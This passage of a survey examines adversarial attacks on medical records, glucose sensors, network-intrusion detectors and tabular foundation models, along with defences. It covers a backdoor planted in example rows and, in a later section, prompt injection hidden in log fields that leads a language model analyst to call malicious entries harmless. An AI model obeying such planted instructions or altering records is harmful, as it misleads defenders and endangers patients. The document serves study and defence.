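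For a record $X$ that the model puts in class $y$, the attack looks for an altered record $X'$ in the other class $y'$ by minimising

$$\max\{z_y(X') - z_{y'}(X'),\ -\kappa\} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |X'_{ij} - X_{ij}|.$$

$z$ is the network's raw score for a class, so the first term measures how far the current answer is ahead of the one the attacker wants. The constant $\kappa$, usually 0, sets how far the new answer has to lead. The sum is the total of all the changes, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. After each step, the algorithm cancels every change smaller than $\lambda$, which leaves a few larger ones. Sun and colleagues wanted few changes because a record with many changes can describe a different illness.

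Changing 3% of the entries, or about 27 of the 912 values in the grid, made the model predict death for more than half of the patients it had correctly expected to live. No value moved by more than 15% of the range between its feature's lowest and highest values. Sun and colleagues had already replaced extreme values, so this range is at most four times the width of the middle half of the data, and the largest change is at most 60% of that width. If the middle half of sodium results ran from 136 to 142 mmol/L, the largest change would be 3.6 mmol/L, which a doctor could easily take for ordinary variation.

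Making a dying patient look safe was harder. The two directions also depended on different measurements:

| Rank | Survivor made to look dying | Dying patient made to look safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sodium (0.64) | Creatinine (1.95) |
| 2 | Carbon dioxide pressure (0.61) | Sodium (1.48) |
| 3 | Bicarbonate (0.57) | Lactate (0.72) |
| 4 | Glucose (0.51) | Bicarbonate (0.56) |
| 5 | Creatinine (0.46) | Blood pH (0.54) |

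The number in brackets is a susceptibility score. For each hour, Sun and colleagues multiplied the largest change in any patient by the share of patients whose value changed, then added up the hourly results. A single unusual patient can therefore raise a measurement's score considerably. Body temperature scored 0.05 or less in both directions. Most of the sensitive entries were in the last hours before the prediction, although sodium, breathing rate and oxygen saturation were also sensitive earlier.

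Sun and colleagues suggest using the scores to decide which blood tests to repeat and how often. They didn't test whether this improves care, and the scores reflect one particular network as much as the patients. In their two sample cases, raising the sodium value several hours before the prediction pushed the model towards predicting survival, while raising it in the final hour pushed the model towards predicting death.

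The attack could also edit each hour separately, including hours when nobody had taken blood. Someone with access to the laboratory system can change only the real results, and each change would shift all the filled-in values together. This kind of tampering could have a higher or lower success rate than the one Sun and colleagues measured.

A false prediction of death wouldn't stand out much, because only 41% of the model's predictions of death were correct even without an attack. Staff used to these errors would have little reason to suspect tampering when another patient recovered after the model had predicted death.

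### Swapping a few diagnosis codes

*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) introduced LAVA, a method for choosing which diagnosis codes to swap in an attack. It aims to change as few codes as possible and to avoid those that an expert would question. LAVA combines a saliency map, which estimates how strongly each code affects the prediction, with an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to some parts of the record than to others.

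Against models that use attention themselves, LAVA reduced the PR-AUC from 0.5 to 0.08. These numbers are ranking scores, not accuracies, and a random ranking scores about the share of patients who have the condition. If 8% of patients had the condition, a score of 0.08 would mean that the model had become useless. If 25% had it, the attack would have pushed most of them towards the bottom of the list. (Researchers have since built a detector against LAVA, which a later section describes.)

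LAVA uses the target's gradients, which few outsiders have. MedAttacker only needs the model's risk score for each version of a record that it submits. It works as follows:

1. Measure how much the score changes when each visit joins the earlier ones, and how much it changes when each code disappears.
2. Draw a visit at random, then a code within it, with a preference for those that had the largest effect.
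3. Try up to ten other codes from the same clinical category, and keep the one that moves the score most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the permitted number of changes. Make the choices that worked more likely, and start again from the original record.

Ye and colleagues allowed five changes within 20 visits. They used three sets of insurance claims, and a quarter of the patients in each set had the disease in question. They attacked Retain (a recurrent network with attention), SAnD (a transformer) and HiTANet (which also takes account of the time between visits). The table shows the share of all test patients for whom the attack turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. The last two columns give averages over the three models for two other methods, random swaps and PWWS, which was designed to replace words in text.

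| Data | Retain | SAnD | HiTANet | Average | Random swaps | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 8.98% | 3.46% | 23.05% | 11.83% | 0.99% | 10.52% |
| Kidney disease | 8.84% | 12.93% | 21.89% | 14.55% | 1.25% | 14.33% |
| Dementia | 14.68% | 4.40% | 26.83% | 15.30% | 1.21% | 14.91% |

Choosing the codes carefully made the attack roughly 10 to 13 times as effective as swapping them at random. The parts that Ye and colleagues designed for medical records added much less, since PWWS did almost as well. Against Retain, LAVA succeeded more often than MedAttacker on the heart failure data (12.34%) and the kidney data (10.85%), but less often on the dementia data (11.39%), so access to the model's internals was evidently not a decisive advantage.

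Ye and colleagues recommend transformers as more robust because one of them, SAnD, resisted attacks best on two datasets. On the kidney data, however, SAnD was easier to mislead than Retain. Allowing more changes also raised the attack's success rate. Against HiTANet on the heart failure data, the rate rose to 30.52% with 15 swaps and to 31.33% with five swaps across 40 visits.

In one published example, changing three diagnosis codes in a patient's record lowered HiTANet's heart failure score from 0.70 to 0.33, below the threshold. Lower back pain became a neck complaint, chronic airway obstruction became a type of chronic bronchitis, and alcohol abuse at the second visit became alcohol dependence in remission.

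Ye and colleagues say that staying within a category keeps the record reasonable to a human reader. That is fair for each swap on its own, but MedAttacker's rule compares each new code only with the one it replaces. The altered record shows the patient in remission at one visit but not at the next, because the third and fourth visits still list alcohol abuse. This is possible, since relapses happen and coding is often inconsistent, but a reviewer who compares the visits would have reason to question it.

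The method also needs a lot of access to the model. Five swaps with ten candidates each take up to 50 queries, and the attack then restarts many times. A doctor whose software shows a risk score could try a few codes by hand, but thousands of versions of one patient's record would stand out in most systems that keep a log. An insurer's model would be even harder to attack if it returned only a decision.

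Later work has targeted other kinds of prediction. *SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) attacks survival models, which hospitals can use to decide which patients are most urgent. It also treats the model as a black box, and uses an ontology, a map of how medical concepts relate, to find compatible codes.

### False readings from a glucose sensor

A person with type 1 diabetes may wear a sensor that measures glucose every five minutes and sends the values to a phone by Bluetooth. A model predicts future glucose levels, an app calculates an insulin dose, and the patient approves it. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) describes an attack that alters the readings on their way to the app, so that the app treats a normal level as high. The patient may then take too much insulin, which can cause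 a coma or death.

In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment and extend it to 12 patients. The model was a bidirectional LSTM. The false readings had to be between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal; 499 was the highest value in the data. For some of the first six patients, the attack changed up to 100% of normal fasting predictions and up to 97.9% of normal after-meal predictions to high ones, but for others the rates were only 67.4% and 44.2%.

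These limits apply to each reading separately, so they would allow a jump from 90 to 200 mg/dL between two readings, though blood glucose doesn't rise that fast. The attack also differs from the ones on diagnosis codes because the model isn't making an obvious mistake. A high prediction is sensible if the last readings are high, so a better model would probably be misled too. A second source for the same fact, such as a finger-prick test, would help.

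Elnawawy and colleagues measure the harm of each false prediction with

$$R_t = S\,(y_t - y'_t)^2,$$

where $y_t$ is the prediction from the true readings at time $t$, $y'_t$ is the one from the altered readings, and $S$ depends on the medical meaning of the error. It is 64 if a low level looks high, 32 if a normal level looks high, and only 2 if a normal level looks low. Moving a prediction from 90 to 210 mg/dL gives $32 \times 120^2 = 460{,}800$. An ordinary distance would treat an equally large error in the other direction as just as serious. Elnawawy and colleagues had no specialists to consult and chose the coefficients themselves, so the exact values mean little.

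*ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) extends the work to models that predict death and sepsis, where the attacker alters pacemaker rates and heart rates. The attacker can also read the patient's other data and keep a false heart rate consistent with the blood pressure. In this system, the patient reviews suspicious readings, and Elnawawy and colleagues warn that a plausible value may look reasonable to someone who is in a hurry or lacks medical knowledge.

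### Language models that read records

Hospitals can also use a language model to answer questions about a patient by reading the record's text or searching the database. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond when the text contains something false. They wrote 300 case descriptions, each with one invented test, sign or disease, and had physicians check them. The models repeated or elaborated on the invented detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model. A prompt that warned them about false information cut the average rate from 66% to 44%. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the rate fell from 53% to 23%.

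*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, classes these planted details as unlike real clinical input because they are intentional misrepresentations. That objection carries less weight here, since adversarial inputs are intentional. But Omar and colleagues needed invented terms so that anything the model said about them was certain to be wrong. Someone committing insurance fraud would more likely add a real disease that the patient doesn't have, and the text alone might not show that it is false. A made-up disease should be easier to catch, because no medical dictionary lists it.

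The number of such errors is also a poor measure of the damage. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put something non-existent into 45 of 100 orthodontics questions. They point out that an invented citation and an invented treatment protocol count as one error each, although a clinician would act on them very differently.

Convincing false notes have also become easier to write. In *The Mirage of LLM Guardrails*, Yadav and Yadav (2026) used commercial language models to change the names, dates and medical conditions in template medical notes. People who looked at the best results couldn't tell them from the originals. The study tested only the documents' appearance, not whether a false note would deceive a clinical model or fit the rest of a patient's history.

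Attackers succeed even more often when they can try several alterations. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, took medical exam questions that the models had answered correctly and let an automated attacker rewrite them for up to five rounds. Its methods included adding distracting stories and physiologically impossible values. On average, 94% of the correct answers became wrong, and the most robust model, o4-mini, failed on 69%. A question counted as a failure if any version produced a wrong answer, so these rates are higher than those for a single alteration. They also come from exam questions, where there is no patient history to contradict a changed value.

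Qiao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EHR-RobustGym*, tested models on a real hospital database with 365,000 patients and more than 500 million entries. They wrote pairs of questions that differ in one condition. The record supports an answer to the "clean" question but not to the "noisy" one, because an entry is missing, a value is missing or different from what the question assumes, or the events don't fit together as the question requires. The test has no attacker, and the researchers never altered the database.

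One noisy question asks for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium first rose above 6.0 mmol/L. The record contains a dose of 10 units at 09:00, but the high potassium result is from 10:00, and no insulin followed. A model that ignores the order of these events answers "10 units". The correct response is that no such dose exists, with supporting evidence from the database.

| Model | Clean questions | Noisy questions |
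|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Average | 62.2% | 37.9% |

Models that were good at finding answers didn't always notice when there was none. Kimi-K2.5 was almost as good as Gemini on the clean questions but 21 points worse on the noisy ones. However, a model also fails if it declines to answer without showing evidence, so some of the failures may have come from models that did notice a problem.

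An altered record often contains a similar discrepancy, like the remission followed by alcohol abuse in the MedAttacker example. The results of Qiao and colleagues give little reason to expect that a language model would notice it while answering a question about the patient. This evidence is indirect, because their test uses a conflict between a question and the record, while tampering usually creates a conflict between two entries.

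Telling the models to check the evidence raised their average score on noisy questions by only about two points, a much smaller effect than the warning had in Omar and colleagues' test. Training on similar tasks with automatic feedback worked far better. It raised the score of Qwen3-14B, a small open model, from 12.1% to 70.4% on clean questions and from 5.9% to 62.6% on noisy ones, where it beat all seven larger models. Half of the test pairs came from question types used in its training, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the format.

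## How can network traffic and logs be altered to mislead security models?

The defender's own software produces security data by measuring the attacker's activity, so a network attacker usually can't edit the data directly the way a hospital clerk with write access can.

Computers send data over a network in small units called packets. A sensor groups the packets that pass between the same two programs into a flow, which is roughly one conversation. When the flow ends, software such as CICFlowMeter turns it into a row of features, including its duration, its number of packets and bytes, and the time between packets. The operating system can also log a program's name and the command that started it when the program starts, and a web server logs the web address that each visitor requested.

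Researchers can edit the finished row of data directly, but a real attacker's activity has to keep working after it is changed. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarizes four conditions that Pierazzi and colleagues set for such changes. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the altered object must still do its job, the change must survive the defender's preprocessing, and the result must be plausible. For instance, a thief who copies files to an outside server can slow the transfer, but the files have to arrive complete.

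### Which values can change together?

Suppose an infected computer sends stolen data in 20 packets totaling 10,000 bytes over 10 seconds. The attacker can delay packets, pad them with meaningless bytes or add extra packets. The table counts only the packets the infected computer sends.

| | Duration | Packets | Bytes | Bytes per second | Average packet size | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
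| Original | 10 s | 20 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.53 s |
| Half the speed | 20 s | 20 | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 1.05 s |
| 100 bytes of padding per packet | 10 s | 20 | 12,000 | 1,200 | 600 | 0.53 s |
| 10 extra packets of 100 bytes | 10 s | 30 | 11,000 | 1,100 | 367 | 0.34 s |

The last three columns are calculated from the first three. The average gap, for example, is the duration divided by one less than the number of packets. An attack developed for images treats all six columns as independent, so it may double the duration to 20 seconds but leave the bytes per second at 1,000. No traffic can produce that row, because 10,000 bytes in 20 seconds is 500 bytes per second. The attack may also lengthen the flow while shortening the gaps, which is possible only with more packets.

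The network's limits make other combinations impossible. A packet on an ordinary Ethernet network carries at most 1,500 bytes, so 20 packets can't carry 40,000 bytes. Lowering the totals is harder than raising them because the stolen data still has to get out. The attacker can, however, compress it or spread it over several flows.

An attacker has little control over the server's side of a connection, and the server's replies affect many of the features recorded for that connection. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) counted 42 of 82 flow features from CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of ordinary traffic and staged attacks, as controllable by the attacker. That count is generous, because some of the 42 depend partly on the server's replies.

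### How many published attacks respect this?

All the surveys used here find that many attacks fall short, but none gives an overall percentage. Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, list 16 attacks with their limitations. They fault four for ignoring dependencies between features and two more for not explaining how they handled correlations. One of the four put negative values into traffic features. Elsewhere they make the same complaint about at least two others of the 16, so about half have this weakness.

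A study's claim that its attack keeps malicious traffic working isn't always reliable. Alatwi and Morisset (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, reviewed 61 studies, including one that presented IDSGAN, an attack meant to preserve the features that make the malicious traffic work. They found that it had altered two of those features.

The March 2026 version of *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, by elShehaby and Matrawy, reviews attacks published since 2022 and singles out only three as practical, with reservations about each:

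- Apruzzese and colleagues add between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets without knowing anything about the model. Blind changes of this kind can also make the traffic easier to detect.
- A 2025 attack by Ennaji and colleagues guesses how the detector reacts from response times, processor load and lost packets. These also vary with ordinary use of the network.
- Debicha and colleagues train a substitute model and use it to alter duration, packet count and bytes. They assume that the attacker has half of the target's training data.

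The first two approaches avoid a problem that most query attacks face in this field. An outsider can't submit a thousand versions of a flow and see which ones raise an alarm, because an intrusion detector's alarms go only to the defender's staff.

Unrealistic tests are still common. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) states that all five attacks in its experiments ignore the dependencies between network features. It describes this omission as less serious for phishing detectors, because a scammer writes the web address and can change most of its features directly.

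### What obeying the rules costs the attacker

Zaro tested how often altered network flows break the formulas that connect their features. Eight formulas (for example, bytes per second = total bytes / duration) held for every unaltered flow in the test. When attacks ignored the formulas, an average of 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke any given formula, depending on the attack.

Checking the eight formulas would therefore catch most of these rows without a false alarm. It would be of little use against someone who can only send packets, because CICFlowMeter calculates all the features from the same packets, so real traffic satisfies the formulas however the attacker alters it. The check can detect only edits made to the rows after CICFlowMeter has produced them.

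*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that enforcing valid values and relationships reduced the severity of most attacks by 52% to 99.84%. Zaro found almost no reduction. In the hardest test, one neural network caught 20.7% of the malicious flows with the formulas enforced and 18.7% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The likely reason the two studies differ, which *FraudBench* also showed for loans, is that the 2025 study seems to have discarded invalid alterations at the end, whereas Zaro's attack recalculated the dependent features after every step.

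The table shows the share of malicious flows that each of four models caught under the strongest attack tried. Zaro let each controllable feature change up to one of two limits and did not enforce the formulas. Under the lower limit, a typical feature could roughly double, and under the higher one it could grow fivefold. Every model wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless flows.

| Model | No alteration | Lower limit | Higher limit | Kind of attack absent from training |
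|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 90.9% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 94.6% | 66.7% | 22.8% |

The attacks had little effect on the tree-based models. Zaro also ran a solver on them, which proved that, for at least 99.8% of the flows, no permitted change within the lower limit would get past the model. This may be because the trees rely on the server's replies and other features that the attacker can't change, but Zaro didn't test that explanation.

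An older experiment suggests that the number of features an attacker can't change matters a great deal. Alatwi and Morisset describe how Apruzzese and colleagues added random amounts to just three features of botnet flows: duration, packets and bytes. Three models, including a random forest, had caught between 93% and 97% of botnet flows, but they caught only 31% to 34% after theChanges. Retraining on altered flows raised this to between 49% and 60%. Removing the three features before training raised it to between 76% and 89%, although a model trained this way also catches fewer unaltered botnet flows than one with all its features. The two experiments used different data and sizes of change, so comparing them doesn't directly measure the effect of features an attacker can't change.

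The last column of Zaro's table covers unaltered attacks of kinds missing from the training data. Zaro left out one kind of attack, tested the model on it, repeated this for six kinds, and averaged the results. XGBoost caught only 4% of password-guessing flows when its training data contained none. An attacker with an unfamiliar method may not need an adversarial input, and a model that detects altered versions of known attacks can still miss most new ones.

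Attackers who alter their traffic also have to adjust as the model changes. elShehaby and Matrawy tested alterations by attackers with full knowledge of three models. The alterations greatly reduced the models' accuracy on the same day. One day later, after the models' daily retraining, accuracy under the same attacks was back above 90%, although the new training data contained no altered flows. Zaro's results also suggest that alterations work less well against a model they weren't designed for. Under the higher limit, the convolutional network caught 22% of flows altered using its own gradients and 76% of those altered using a substitute model's gradients. But elShehaby and Matrawy observed only two rounds of retraining, and their attacks edited the features directly, so it remains unclear from their experiment how long an alteration of real traffic stays useful.

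### Models that take their examples with the question

A tabular foundation model gives attackers a second target in the labelled example rows it receives with each question, which are called its context. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that the answers of one such model, TabPFNv2, closely follow a weighted vote:

$$p(c \mid x) \approx \sum_i a_i(x)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i = c].$$

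Here $a_i(x)$ is the weight that the model gives to example $i$ when it classifies row $x$, and $y_i$ is the label of that example. A few examples usually get most of the weight. If the three most similar examples have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and are all labeled "attack", the model classifies the row as an attack. If someone changes the first label to "harmless", that class gets a weight of 0.6 against 0.4 for "attack", and the model classifies the row as harmless. Another model, TabICLv2, behaves more as if it averaged the examples of each class and picked the class with the nearest average. Despite this difference, false labels on the most central examples lowered accuracy by similar amounts, 3.7 percentage points for TabPFNv2 and 3.3 for TabICLv2, on average over 24 datasets.

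In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (November 2026), Nassiri, Challa and colleagues compared four ways to attack such models. They tested TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT, which contains traffic from household devices, some infected by botnets. Each run used 2,000 labelled rows and 1,000 test rows, and the table gives averages over five runs for the two foundation models.

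| Attack | Measure | CIC-IDS2017: TabPFN-2.5 / TabICL | N-BaIoT: TabPFN-2.5 / TabICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, 20% budget | Accuracy | 98.9% / 88.2% | 99.6% / 86.9% |
| Backdoor in 10 of 2,000 examples | Marked attacks accepted | 95.9% / 99.7% | 100% / 99.7% |
| Selection of genuine examples, 20% budget | Accuracy | 99.6% / 99.7% | 99.9% / 99.9% |
| Altered test row | Largest advantage over random noise | 38 / 35 points | 54 / 51 points |

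The backdoor was by far the most efficient attack. The attacker sets a few columns of ten example rows to an extreme value, labels these rows harmless, and later puts the same values into a malicious row. The models learned the association immediately, and at the largest budget on CIC-IDS2017 they stayed at least 99.8% accurate on rows without those values. However, the main version of the attack used values ten standard deviations from the average, which even a crude check for extreme values would detect. XGBoost classified none of the altered malicious rows as harmless, but only because Nassiri and colleagues had trained it on clean data, so this result doesn't show that it resists backdoors.

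Selecting genuine examples is the most interesting case for detection, because none of the rows is false. The attacker can't change a value or a label and only influences which rows the defender uses. For every candidate row, Nassiri and colleagues calculated the distance to the nearest row of the opposite class,

$$d_i = \min_{j:\, y_j \neq y_i} \|x_i - x_j\|_2,$$

and filled up to a fifth of the context with the rows closest to that class. The idea was to crowd the boundary with confusing cases. An attacker might achieve something similar by sending harmless traffic that resembles an attack, if the defender draws examples from recent traffic and labels them correctly.

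A detector that inspects rows one at a time cannot detect this manipulation. The defender would have to examine the examples as a group, for instance by comparing their distances to the opposite class with those in a random sample.

In this experiment, the selection did no systematic harm, even on the tenth of the test rows closest to the other class. TabPFN-2.5's accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 went from 99.76% to 99.60%, which is within the variation between runs. All three models solve both datasets almost perfectly, so a little crowding at the boundary may not matter. Nassiri and colleagues warn against generalising from the one selection rule they tried, and a harder dataset could give a different result.

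In the fourth attack, the attacker leaves the context intact and alters the row to be classified. Nassiri and colleagues also added random noise of the same size for comparison. With the largest changes allowed on CIC-IDS2017, the attack on TabICL did only 0.6 points better than noise. The model was fragile even to random changes, and the attacker's calculations added almost nothing. XGBoost was vulnerable too. With the largest changes allowed on N-BaIoT, the attack changed 65% of its answers, compared with 26% for noise.

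XGBoost may have been weaker here than in Zaro's tests because Nassiri and colleagues let the attacker change every feature, including the server's replies, and enforced none of the formulas. They also trained XGBoost on far fewer rows and removed seven features of CIC-IDS2017 that separated attacks from harmless traffic almost on their own. They acknowledge that the result doesn't show that anyone could generate such traffic.

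### Putting altered rows into the examples as a defence

A defender can also use the context to make a model more robust. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, by Djilani and colleagues, tests this on loans, phishing addresses and intensive-care patients, with attacks that obey the feasibility constraints. The defence works as follows:

1. Split the example rows into five parts.
2. Use four parts as the context, and attack the rows in the fifth.
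3. Replace the fifth part with its altered rows, but keep the correct labels.
4. Do the same for the other parts, then repeat the whole process up to 20 times. Start each alteration from the original row, so that the changes don't accumulate.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. The table shows the share of cases in the class of interest, such as phishing addresses, that TabPFNv2 still classified correctly.

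| Data | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, altered examples | Attack, retrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 59.7% | 9.0% | 41.2% | 12.0% |
| Phishing addresses | 97.1% | 25.2% | 69.4% | 31.2% |
| Intensive care | 70.7% | 30.8% | 51.5% | 31.1% |

Altering the examples helped much more than ordinary adversarial training, which adjusts the model's weights. It lowered accuracy on unaltered data by no more than about two points in both models tested, TabPFNv2 and TabICL.

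The protection depends heavily on the attack the defender uses to prepare the examples. The results above come from a strong attack that combines gradients with an evolutionary search. When Djilani and colleagues prepared the examples with the gradient part alone, TabPFNv2 correctly classified 95% of phishing addresses altered by that same method but only 26% of those altered by the full attack, hardly more than without a defence.

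Some conventional networks also did better after adversarial training. One of them, STG, still recognised 90% of phishing addresses under the full attack. On the loan data, however, the training made STG useless, because it then recognised only 17% of the class of interest even without an attack.

Keeping the context secret helps in some cases. On the loan data, an attacker with the exact context reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9%, while one with a tenth of the context reduced it only to 46%. On the intensive-care data, the figures were 31% and 37%, so secrecy would have helped the hospital little.

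Nassiri and colleagues recommend checking where example rows come from and whether their labels are correct. A defender who deliberately adds altered examples to the context needs records of each row's source and label even more, because a detector can't tell from the values alone whether the defender or an attacker put an altered row there.

### Instructions planted in logs

Logs offer attackers a more direct route, because some log fields copy text that the attacker wrote. The sender of a request chooses the web address and browser name that a web server records, the username that a login system stores, and the domain name that other logs contain. If a security team uses a language model to read the log, the model receives the attacker's text along with the evidence of the attack, and that text can include instructions for the model, which is called prompt injection.

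*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that the defender delivers the attacker's message to the language model. The attacker needs no password or access to the logging system, since an attack on a public web server produces a log entry anyway. The attacker only has to suspect that a language model will read that entry.

They tested this in May 2026 with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The model had to do one of three jobs that analysts do: classify a log entry, summarise the incident or recommend a response. Each test used 200 artificial log entries, of which 120 were malicious and contained planted text. The text took one of four forms. It ordered the model to disregard its instructions, claimed to come from someone in authority, imitated the log's formatting so that the entry seemed to end with a harmless verdict, or posed as encoded data. Pandey and Bhujang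 combined these with four settings:

- With no defence, the model received the log fields as plain text.
- With marked fields, tags surrounded each field and the instructions told the model to treat the contents as untrusted data.
- With filtering, software also replaced suspicious keywords before the model saw them.
- With fixed answers, the fields had tags but no filter, and the software forced the output into one of a few prepared forms.

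An attack counted as successful if the model called the entry harmless, left out or played down the attack in its summary, or advised against acting. Direct orders never worked in classification and worked in at most 15% of cases in the other tasks. Text imitating encoded data never worked, but it was still readable, so this result doesn't show whether real encoding would work. The other two forms often succeeded.

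| Task and planted text | No defence | Marked fields | Filtering | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, false authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, imitated format | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, false authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary, imitated format | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation, false authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation, imitated format | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

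Each percentage has a margin of error of up to 9 points. Summaries were the easiest to manipulate, probably because the model can leave something out without stating anything false. Pandey and Bhujang report that the imitated format hardly ever led to an explicit "harmless" verdict in a summary, so a program that looks for such verdicts would miss the attack. But this count is doubtful because the one summary they print says the entry was classified as harmless.

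Pandey and Bhujang rank fixed answers as the strongest defence. On average, attacks succeeded 11.8% of the time against fixed answers, 13.2% against filtering and 26.6% with no defence. These averages include two forms of attack text that rarely work. For the two that do work, the success rates were practically the same, at 23.5% against fixed answers and 22.5% against filtering. The defences' effect on harmless entries is unknown, since the paper gives no results for the 80 included in each test. A filter that removes keywords may also remove useful evidence.

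The percentages may not apply to the models that security teams use now. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulation based on earlier research, which predicted that direct orders would succeed in 92% of undefended classifications, but none did. A newer model's results could differ from GPT-4o mini's just as much, in either direction. The test also left out systems that let the model search the logs itself or carry out a response, where a successful instruction could do more damage.

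Planted instructions are easier for a person to notice than altered traffic. A flow that lasts 20 seconds instead of 10 looks ordinary, but a browser name that contains instructions for classifying the entry does not. The attack escapes notice only if nobody reads the raw log. That is quite likely when a team uses a language model because it has too many entries to read, and an analyst who gets only the summary has no reason to open the original entry.

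Pandey and Bhujang therefore recommend that the software show which field each piece of text came from, and that the model cite the fields that support any verdict that activity is harmless. If the verdict is based on text planted in the name of the visitor's browser, an analyst who follows the citation will find it.

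## Can manipulated records be recognised as anomalies?

The cheapest check for manipulation tests a record against its feasibility constraints. Itzhakev and colleagues wrote a procedure that keeps an altered record valid during an attack, and a defender can turn its four steps into questions:

- Is every value within its permitted range?
- Does it have the right type, such as a whole number for a count?
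- Do fields that can't change, such as a date of birth, match an earlier copy?
- Do values that depend on each other still agree?

Checking whether a value agrees with the rest of a record is easy where a formula exists. A patient who is 1.70 metres tall and weighs 85 kilograms has a body mass index of 29.4, so an entry of 24 is wrong. Other columns have no usable formula. The study's intensive-care data includes columns from APACHE, a system for scoring how ill a patient is, but lacks some of the measurements needed to calculate them. Itzhakev and colleagues therefore train a regression model on unaltered records to predict such a column from the others, and the attack fills in the prediction. A defender could train the same kind of model and compare its prediction with the recorded value. But the model also makes errors on unaltered records, so the defender would have to accept differences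 of that size and would miss smaller alterations.

All seven attacks in the study correct their records with this procedure, so a defender with the same rules would catch few of them. The remaining option is to look for records that are possible but unusual.

### Three ways to measure how unusual a record is

An isolation forest measures how many random cuts it takes to separate a record from the rest, such as one patient's heart rate of 180 from four others' rates of 70, 75, 80 and 85.

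1. Pick a column at random (here there is only one), and a random point between its lowest and highest values.
2. Cut the data there, and keep the side that contains the record in question.
3. Repeat until that record is alone, and count the cuts.
4. Do the same with many random sequences of cuts, and take the average.

The first cut has a 95/110, or 86%, chance of falling between 85 and 180, which would isolate the patient with the rate of 180. Isolating that patient takes 1.1 cuts on average, compared with about 3.5 for the patient with the rate of 80. A low average marks an anomaly, so extreme values are easy to find, but ordinary values in an odd combination usually take more cuts to isolate.

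An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. *CANShield* (2022), a paper on intrusion detection in vehicles, explains that an autoencoder can be used as a detector because, if it has learned only from normal data, it should rebuild abnormal data badly. For example, suppose that patients' highest and average blood pressures, each expressed in standard deviations from its mean, are usually almost equal. A very simple autoencoder could store only the midpoint of the two values and use it for both when rebuilding the record.

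| | Record | Stored number | Rebuilt record | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (1.0, 0.8) | 0.9 | (0.9, 0.9) | 0.01 |
| Altered | (1.0, −0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.64 |

Neither value in the altered record is extreme, but the combination is unusual, which raises the error. Itzhakev and colleagues raise an alarm when the error is more than two standard deviations above the mean error on honest records.

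SHAP values describe a model's response to a record by measuring how far each feature pushed the output up or down. Suppose a model's average predicted risk of death is 0.10. For one patient, knowing only the lactate level raises the prediction to 0.20, knowing only the age raises it to 0.15, and knowing both raises it to 0.35. Lactate adds 0.10 if it is considered first and 0.20 if it is considered after age, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.15. Age adds 0.05 if it is considered first and 0.15 if it is considered after lactate, so its SHAP value is 0.10. The two SHAP values add up to 0.25, the full rise from 0.10 to 0.35.

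To use them for detection, Itzhakev and colleagues record the lowest and highest SHAP value of each feature among honest records. They flag a new record if at least one of its SHAP values falls outside these limits. (Other researchers train a second model on SHAP values, which the next section covers.)

### Comparing a record with the class it has joined

All three methods need genuine records for comparison. Most anomaly detectors use all of these records, but Itzhakev and colleagues build a separate detector for each class and apply the one for the class that the model predicts. Suppose someone alters a dying patient's record so that the model predicts survival. The record may still resemble those of other dying patients, so it won't stand out among all patients, but it may stand out among survivors.

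They tested this on three datasets:

| Data | Records | Features | Features open to change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 4,971 | 115 | 109 | Hateful or not |
| Intensive-care patients | 83,978 | 74 | 45 | Death or survival |
| Video broadcasts | 54,825 | 23 | 9 | High or low resolution |

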